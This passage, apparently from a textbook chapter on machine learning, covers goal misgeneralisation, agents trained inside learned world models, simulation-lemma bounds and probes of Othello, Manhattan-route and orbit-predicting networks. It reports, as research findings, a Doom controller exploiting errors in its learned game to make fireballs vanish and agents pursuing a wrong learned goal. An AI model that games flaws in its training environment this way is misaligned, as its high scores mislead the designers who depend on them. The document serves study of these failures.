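*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such evidence has to be. In one game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or the corner. With domain randomisation, the mouse still learned to run to the corner unless about 10% of the levels were of this kind. In a second game, with cheese on a dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

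Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 point in the other levels and nothing in these. Its average is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train against *regret*, which is the difference between the best score possible in a level $\theta$ and the score the policy actually gets:

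$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $V(\pi, \theta)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Training then minimizes the policy's worst regret across all levels. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those levels are. Training on the levels with the lowest scores would be less useful, since some mazes are impossible to solve and every policy has zero regret in them.

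In practice, a second program stores levels in which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on those. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels were revealing. The best version also made small edits to the stored levels and calculated the highest possible score exactly. It avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

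The best possible score can rarely be calculated exactly outside such simple games, so other versions estimated it from the agent's highest score so far. This failed in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The agent rarely scored highly in the revealing levels, so its regret there looked small, and the editing method did worse than domain randomisation. If there were no revealing levels to begin with, the method could work only if its edits could create some. It also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, which are the ones a designer is most likely to have overlooked.

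Another approach is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can follow. In its training environment, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Before testing the agent anywhere else, the researchers could see from the tree that it had not learned the general task. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, which Shah and colleagues would class as a failure of capability. The experiment shows that a readable policy can reveal a dependence on fixed positions, but it is weaker evidence that a readable policy would reveal a wrong goal that the agent pursues competently.

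In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents had a single target, such as a red cross, and others had one target followed by another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two targets. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

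Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept some attraction to their first target after training on a second. When both targets were red, the agents became more attracted to red and learned less about the second target's shape. Brown and Young built a simple model of how these attractions develop during training, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained in ways that were not used to fit it. The order of training affected the final preferences, so adding revealing levels late may work less well than including them from the start, although the experiment did not test this directly.

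## An agent trained inside its own model of a game

People write most of the simulators in which agents train, but a neural network can also learn to simulate an environment. It trains on recordings of a game or a robot until it can predict what happens next, and an agent then practises in the network's world model instead of the real environment. The model's mistakes become part of the environment in which the agent trains.

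David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018 and described it in *World Models*, which has the same title as the 2026 survey.

### How the learned game worked

The task was a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

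Their agent had three parts. The *compressor* reduced each frame of the game to a list of 64 numbers, $z_t$, from which it could redraw a rough version of the image. The *predictor* was a network with a memory, $h_t$, that it updated at every step. From the current frame, the memory and the player's action $a_t$, it estimated the probabilities of the possible next frames and of the player's death, $d_{t+1}$:

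$$P(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

The *controller* chose the action by multiplying $z_t$ and $h_t$ by a set of weights. It had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, while the other two parts had about six million between them.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They trained the compressor on the frames and the predictor on the sequences, then trained the controller with the predictor in place of the real game. The predictor supplied each new frame as a list of 64 numbers, the controller responded with an action, and the game ended when the predictor's output indicated that the player had died. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller's weights to make the player survive as long as possible. The controller played real Doom only after this training.

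The predictor learned much of the game from random play. It stopped the player at the walls and kept track of several fireballs at once, but it could not keep the number of monsters constant.

### A policy that stopped the fireballs

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear, which no player movement can do in real Doom.

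*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the paper, gives two reasons. The predictor had learned only from random play, so it could be badly wrong in situations that random players rarely reach, and nothing kept the controller out of them. The controller also received the predictor's memory $h_t$, which in the learned game is the internal state of the game engine and is never visible to a normal player. The controller could therefore adapt to the engine itself and push it into states that produced no fireballs.

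This is an exploit in the same sense as the twitching of Sims's swimmers, because it works only where the learned game differs from Doom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". As with the swimmers, the exploit does not show that the controller represented the error.

The repair is different, though, because Sims could find the faulty collision code and rewrite it, while the rules of the learned game were spread over more than a million weights. The usual remedy is to collect more data from the situations the policy reaches. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber outline a loop in which the controller plays the real game, the predictor trains on the new recordings, and the controller then trains again in the improved copy. For Doom, they found a simpler remedy.

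### Why a more random game helped

The predictor gives probabilities, so the learned game draws each next frame at random. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after the ± signs show how much the scores varied.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in real Doom |
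|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

The predictor can assign separate probabilities to a monster firing and not firing. At a temperature of 0.10, it almost never sampled the outcome in which a fireball forms, so the monsters failed to shoot whatever the player did. Almost any policy would have survived, so the near-perfect score of 2,086 did not require a clever exploit. The controller had no reason to learn to dodge, and in real Doom it did no better than random movement.

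At higher temperatures, the fireballs returned and their paths became less predictable. A trick that depends on the predictor responding in one exact way then often fails, while dodging fireballs still tends to work. Domain randomisation discourages exploits for a similar reason, but it varies the simulator's settings, whereas temperature varies each prediction of a single model. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than Doom, and the controller did better in Doom than in the learned game. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard for the controller to learn much, though the resulting policy was more consistent.

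The scores in the learned game fell steadily as the temperature rose. A designer with no access to real Doom would have seen the best results at 0.10 and chosen one of the worst controllers. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only because they had the real game to test in.

### How much a small error can matter

The *simulation lemma* bounds how far a policy's score in a learned world can differ from its score in the real one. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

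Let $T$ be the real world's transition rule and $\hat T$ the learned version. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The value $V_T(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its average discounted total in the real world, which can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The error of the learned world is measured by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $T$ and $\hat T$ assign to any event at the next step. If this error is at most $\delta$ for every state and action, then

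$$\left|V_T(\pi) - V_{\hat T}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is because the learned world sends at most $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong states at each step. From a wrong state, all the later rewards could be wrong, for a loss of at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where the factor of $\gamma$ appears because those rewards start one step later. The same loss can occur at every step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies it by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

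With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100, so an error of one part in a thousand per step can change a policy's value by almost a tenth of the range.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this calculation counts some probability more than once, because a run that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong afresh. They prove a tighter bound:

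$$\left|V_T(\pi) - V_{\hat T}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

In the same example this gives 9.0. The improvement matters more for larger errors. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the original bound is 99, which is almost no guarantee, while the new one is about 50. No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In the real environment of that case, an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the learned copy, at each step it has a probability $\delta$ of entering a state where it gets no reward from then on.

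The possible loss doubles when the learned world is used to choose a policy, because the chosen policy's score there may be too high and the best policy's score too low. In the example, the chosen policy could be up to 18 points worse in the real world than the best one.

### Why training undermines the guarantee

The bound assumes that the error is small for every state and action. Nobody can check this in a game like Doom, so developers usually measure the average error on recorded data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses an average:

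$$\left|V_T(\pi) - V_{\hat T}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, and $d_\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action in the learned world. The average therefore depends on the policy and can differ greatly between policies.

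Suppose the learned Doom is perfect except in one corner of the room, where its predictions are completely wrong and the monsters never fire. Random players spend 0.1% of their time in that corner, so the model's average error on their games is 0.001. If a controller walks into the corner and stays there, the model's average error is close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Training selects policies for their score in the learned game, so it favours places where that game is easier than the real one, and it would tend to find this corner. If the predictor had wrongly filled the corner with fireballs, the controller would have avoided it, and the mistake would have done little harm unless the corner was a good place to stand.

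A learned world could in principle be wrong without misleading anyone about which policy is better. It might, for instance, rate two policies as equal when one is slightly better in reality, but never put the worse one ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether this is possible. It defines two worlds $T$ and $T'$ as exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

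$$V_T(\pi) > V_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_{T'}(\pi') > V_{T'}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that, when policies can vary continuously, any two worlds with different rankings contain a pair of policies where switching from one to the other helps in one world and hurts in the other, unless every policy has the same value in one of the worlds. For any policy, each world has a direction in which a small change improves the policy's value fastest. If the two worlds' directions differ for any policy, some small change to it helps in one world and hurts in the other. If the directions agree for every policy, the two rankings must be identical. The problem remains even among policies that are already close to the best.

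The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions. It shows that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that training will find it. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal of more than $\varepsilon$ points in both worlds becomes possible. With $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent plans, the limit is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

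For $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ this is about 33 steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 plans about 100 steps ahead, and at that distance the reversal can reach 9 points.

The bounds behind these guarantees are already tight, so better mathematics will not improve them much. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from how the learned world is trained.

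### Learned worlds in 2025 and 2026

Engineers accept these risks because practice in the real world can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents for robotics, scientific experiments and similar work should practise mostly in a learned model of the world. They would occasionally act in the real world to test what they had learned and collect data to correct the model.

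*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third agent in the Dreamer series, which also trains inside its own model. It was the first agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human players. It kept playing the real game during training, so its model could learn from the situations that each new policy reached.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, entirely on a fixed set of recordings of Minecraft play. It first learned to predict video of the game, then to imitate the recorded players and predict rewards, and finally to improve its policy by practising inside its own model of the game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it in the real game without having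 practised there.

Two features of the training probably limited exploitation. Each practice session began from a recorded situation, and the agent was penalized for departing too far from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the players. Both features tend to keep an agent in situations like those in the recordings, where the model should be most accurate. They also limit how far it can improve on the recorded players.

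The simulation lemma offers little assurance that an agent like this will do about as well in the real game as in its model. Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so it plans roughly 333 steps ahead. If rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the error were again 0.001 per step, even the tighter bound would allow a difference of about 83 points out of 333. The diamonds Dreamer 4 found in real Minecraft are much better evidence that what it learned in its model works in the game.

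Google DeepMind's Genie 3 learned from varied video of games and the real world, and it generates many kinds of scenes that a user can move through. Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2025 that such models still struggled with the precise physics of objects, which limited their usefulness for training agents. They were introducing a rival design, but Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, also warn against treating realistic video as proof that a model has learned how the world works. They argue that a blurred texture does little harm, but a glass that shatters before it hits the floor means that the model has cause and effect wrong.

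Problems like the vanishing fireballs have also appeared in robot training. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies in a learned video simulator and reports that the simulator's errors build up over long sequences, until it sometimes shows a task succeeding when the real attempt would have failed. A policy trained on these sequences learns to produce the false successes. *WoVR* therefore starts some practice sessions near a task's difficult moments, such as those where the current policy fails, so that fewer errors have built up when the policy reaches them.

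*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains another model to estimate how unreliable each predicted sequence is, and gives the least reliable ones less influence on the policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a third system, World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's runs back into its world model, much as Ha and Schmidhuber proposed. The reason the survey gives is that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

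These remedies depend on noticing when a prediction is unreliable, which is hard to do by eye. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes these failures as fluent and visually plausible but disconnected from reality. An error can enter when the model encodes an observation, predicts the next state or draws the result, and an early error grows through the later stages.

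### Testing whether a model follows the real dynamics

An agent's success in the real environment shows that its policy works, but the model behind the policy could still be wrong. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, October 2026) presented a way to test the model directly. It studied models that predict in a *latent* space, meaning they predict an internal code for the environment's state instead of an image.

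Let $f$ be the true rule that takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ to the next state, and let $\hat f$ be the model's rule for its codes. Let $r(s)$ be the code that the model gives to state $s$. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model *faithful* if

$$\hat f\big(r(s), a\big) = r\big(f(s,a)\big) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

and if no two states share a code. The equation means that encoding the present and predicting forward gives the same result as waiting for the future and encoding that.

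Their main measure is *latent rollout consistency*. The model sees only the start of an episode and the list of actions, and predicts the codes for the following steps. The researchers compare these predictions with the codes the model produces when it observes the actual episode. A perfect match scores 100%, and a model that does no better than always predicting the average code scores 0%. A model could score well by giving everything nearly the same code, so the researchers also train small networks to read positions and speeds from the codes. Other researchers use this method to look for board states in networks that predict Othello moves.

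The researchers tested three systems on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct what it observes and to predict reward. TD-MPC2 also learns from reward but does not reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own future codes, and a separate planner uses those predictions to choose actions. The researchers trained one version of each system on exact physical measurements and another on images. On the cart task, the consistency of predictions ten steps ahead was as follows:

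| System | Trained on exact measurements | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The image versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks despite poor predictions. LeWM, by contrast, predicted well from images ten steps ahead but earned a reward of only 151 on the cart task, compared with 757 when it received exact measurements. Swinging the pole upright takes longer than LeWM's predictions stayed accurate, and it had no separately trained policy to make up for that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the systems solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment.

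Part of the problem was that a single image does not show speed. When the researchers supplied the true speeds along with the images, TD-MPC2's consistency rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward hardly changed. DreamerV3 did not benefit. In another experiment, they replaced the images with the exact measurements, scrambled by a reversible formula that lost no information. LeWM solved the task after one layer of scrambling but not after two, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

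The test may be somewhat unfair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. It used episodes with random actions, but these two reward-trained models had learned from the experience of their own improving policies, so they may be more accurate in the situations those policies reach. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random behaviour as the test. The tasks are also few and simple. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as proof that every such model is unfaithful.

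### Whether a model only has to be right about reward

A defender of these systems could reply that a model shouldn't be judged by how faithfully it reproduces the game. Its purpose is to help an agent earn reward, so errors that don't affect reward don't matter. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly wrote that a learned game could replace the real one if it was "sufficiently accurate for its purpose". Their predictor got the number of monsters wrong, but the best controller still lasted well beyond the 750 steps needed to solve the task.

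*Value equivalence* is a formal version of this view. Two models are equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates if both lead to the same updates to those estimates, even if they represent the world differently. A well-known example is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. The model predicts quantities relevant to MuZero's decisions and does not have to reproduce the board. The survey *World Models* supports part of the argument, noting that the model with the most accurate predictions is not always the most useful one for learning a policy.

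How accurate an agent's model needs to be also depends on how the agent uses it. In another of Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments, a controller learned to drive by training in the real racing game, using the predictor's memory only as an extra input. Adding this input raised its average score from 632 to 906. False predictions could not earn the controller any reward, because its reward came from the real game.

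The reply is much weaker when the agent trains inside the model, because what matters for reward then depends on what the agent does. How a monster responds to an odd sequence of steps made no difference to the random players in the recordings, but it became decisive once the controller learned to move that way. Value equivalence holds only for the policies in the chosen set, and training can produce policies outside it. A designer would have to predict which policies training might produce in order to know which errors were harmless.

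There is also evidence that a model trained only on what matters for reward learns less well. The third version of Dreamer learns both by predicting reward and value and by reconstructing what it observes. Experiments removing each source of learning in turn showed that the agent depended mainly on reconstruction, which is not specific to the task. This suggests that learning about the world in general can be an effective way to learn what matters for reward, though it does not prove that a good policy needs a faithful model.

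An unfaithful model may be good enough for an agent that has one fixed task and whose designer can test it in the real environment. It is less suitable for a new task, which may depend on something the model left out. It is also a poor source for anyone who wants to learn what is happening in the environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that a successful agent may keep some of the missing information in its policy or value estimates, so a person who examined only the model would not find it.

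## Othello boards, Manhattan streets and planetary orbits

In the previous cases, an agent's actions gave researchers some evidence of what it had learned about its environment. Many other networks only predict sequences, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. A network that predicts well might have learned the process that produces the sequences, or only a large collection of patterns that give the same predictions. To find out which, researchers use sequences whose source they know exactly, such as the moves of a board game.

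### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, and the same disc can change many times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 squares in the order of play, with each square represented by an arbitrary symbol. The network learned to predict the next symbol without being given the board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still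 only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

To find out whether the network represented the board, the researchers used *probes*, small classifiers like the one that Baker and colleagues trained on the memory of their hide-and-seek agents. Here, the probe had to predict whether each square was empty, black or white from the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If $x$ is the list of 512 activations at one layer, the probe computes

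$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights fitted to examples. The product $Wx$ gives each of the three answers a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, got as few as 1.7% wrong. A flexible probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried nonlinear probes on an untrained network. Those probes got about 26% wrong, which suggests that the trained network had learned to encode the board in its activations.

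A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations partway through a prediction until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc changed from white to black. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Without the edit, the predictions still fitted the original board and averaged 2.68 errors per case, which the edit reduced to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

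The edits are stronger evidence than the probes because they show that the network's predictions depend on the representation the probes found. Later work suggests that the result extends to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

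Li and colleagues took the failure of the linear probes to mean that the network represented the board in a complicated way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the representation was simple. The network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white, which the probes had been trained to detect.

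Let $c$ be a disc's colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, and let $p$ be the colour of the player about to move. Then $m = c\,p$ is $+1$ if the disc belongs to that player and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. To recover the colour from the network's version, a probe has to compute

$$c = m\,p$$

A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, so it cannot multiply $m$ (whether a disc belongs to the player to move) by $p$ (whose turn it is) to get the disc's color. If it treats "mine" as black, it is right on black's turns and wrong on white's.

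Linear probes for black and white were about 75% accurate. On average, a little under half the squares are empty during a game, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 99.6% accurate. Editing the board also became simpler, because the researchers could change a disc's owner by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. There were 0.10 errors per case with this edit, compared with 2.72 without it.

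The network's version suits its task better than the human one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. People think of the discs as black and white because they see those colors on the board, but Othello-GPT was never shown a board.

This ontology mismatch is small, and the translation is unusually exact, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one version into the other. It still misled the researchers about how the network worked, but their nonlinear probes were flexible enough to make the translation, so they found the board. In a world that people understand less well than Othello, researchers might not know what to look for, and they could mistake a probe's 75% accuracy for evidence of a poor world model.

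Othello-GPT's internal board does not fully explain its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. The network may have learned shortcuts for late positions, where almost every empty square is a legal move. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both.

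### Two tests for a recovered map

Even near-perfect prediction of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into the columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

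Two proposed tests examine longer continuations. Both apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the *compression* test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the network should permit the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, the sequences lead to different states. If a continuation is legal in only one of those states, the network should permit it after the sequence that leads to that state but not after the other.

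A map of four junctions shows how the tests work. Junction A is in the north-west corner of a square, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. Two-way streets join A to B, A to C, and C to D, but no street joins B and D. Every route starts at A, and N, S, E and W stand for the four directions.

The routes S and SEW both end at C, where the legal turns are north and east. Suppose a network learned from routes that double back only at dead ends. After S, it permits only east, because north would lead back to A. After SEW, it permits only north, because east would lead back to D. The network fails the compression test because it permits different turns after two routes that end at the same junction.

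The routes E and SE, which end at B and D, illustrate the distinction test. West is the only legal turn from either junction, so distinguishing them requires looking two turns ahead, because WS is legal from B but not from D. Suppose another network tracks only whether it is on the east or west side of the square. On the west side it permits north, south and east, with east as its top prediction, and on the east side it permits only west. Its top prediction is always legal, and it passes the compression test because two routes to the same junction always end on the same side. But it permits WS after both E and SE, so it fails the distinction test.

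To turn these tests into scores, Vafa and colleagues use the shortest continuations that separate two states. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the states, let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at the last turn. For junctions B and D, and continuations of up to four turns, this set contains WS and WEWS. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the continuations that the network permits after the two routes. Its *recall* is the share of $B$ that it handles correctly:

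$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_1 \setminus L_2)|}{|B|}$$

Here $L_1 \setminus L_2$ means the continuations in $L_1$ that are not in $L_2$. The network that distinguishes only east from west has a recall of 0. The network that avoids doubling back has a recall of ½, because it separates the junctions by WS but never permits WEWS.

*Precision* is the share of the network's separating continuations that are actually legal from $q_1$ and illegal from $q_2$. In the compression test the two states are the same, so there should be no separating continuations. A pair of routes scores 1 if the network has none and 0 if it has any.

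### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan. They generated three sets of routes from the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. One set contained the shortest path for each ride, another contained the shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks through the streets. Each sequence gave a route's start, destination and compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next item.

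The networks gave good directions. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the current junction from the networks' activations with more than 90% accuracy, but the networks did less well on the new tests.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Junction read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
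|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. A perfect map would score 1 on each of the new tests.

One could argue that the tests were unfair to the networks trained on shortest paths. A shortest path never doubles back, so a network that predicts such paths should reject many legal turns, as the first network on the toy map did. Its scores would then reflect what taxi routes look like rather than any mistake about the streets. This explanation fits the finding that compression was worse at junctions with more two-way streets, where a route has more chances to double back.

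This defence doesn't help the network trained on random walks, which had seen every kind of legal turn and still failed the compression test for half the states. But the compression test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. If each continuation had 50 turns, the network would have to agree with itself 1,500 times in a row. With one random slip in every 2,000 turns, it would pass only about 47% of the time:

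$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{1500} \approx 0.47$$

A score of 0.50 could come from a nearly correct map with occasional slips. To check for this, the researchers reconstructed the map implied by each network's directions. They kept the real junctions and had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of them. An algorithm then fitted streets to these routes, using real ones wherever it could and adding a false one only when a route required it. For comparison, they also reconstructed maps from correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate.

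The map drawn from the corrupted routes was still fairly close to Manhattan, but the map drawn from the network's routes had many impossible streets. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to pass over neighbouring streets. This suggests that the network's errors were not just random slips in reading a correct map.

The researchers then tested what happened when a driver had to leave the planned route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. The share of the shortest-path network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69% with detours at 1% of turns, and to 8% with detours at 10%. These failures are harder to dismiss than the test scores, because the network was giving directions along streets that did not exist.

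The random-walk network, which was trained on random turns, still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random turns replaced half of its own, and 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters. Its map was incoherent by the compression test but good enough for this task.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, which supports the earlier evidence from probes and edits. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 human championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games remained valid. Human experts rarely make bad moves on purpose, so their games cover fewer situations. The championship data set was also much smaller, so it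 is unclear how much of the difference came from the type of game.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his law also applied to problems that Kepler's could not solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

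They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at intervals of a week or six months. A network with 109 million adjustable numbers learned to predict the next position. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested for a world model by retraining the network on a small amount of data for a new task. Every learning system has to generalize from a few examples to new cases, and a network with a Newtonian model should do so according to Newton's laws. In the main test, they made 100 small data sets in which the answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The retrained network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

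In another test, they retrained the network to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five groups of simulated solar systems, and found a different formula for each. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which has no physical meaning. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

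Part of this failure may come from the test. If a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that sees only positions can't easily work out the mass or the force, which is proportional to it. But not knowing the masses wouldn't prevent a network from learning that the force weakens with distance, and three of the five formulas leave out distance.

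The network had little need to learn about forces, because Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same positions for a single planet. The data couldn't determine which one it learned, just as the training levels in CoinRun couldn't determine whether the agent learned to seek the coin or the right-hand wall. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design decided the result, and that a few changes would lead to a different one.

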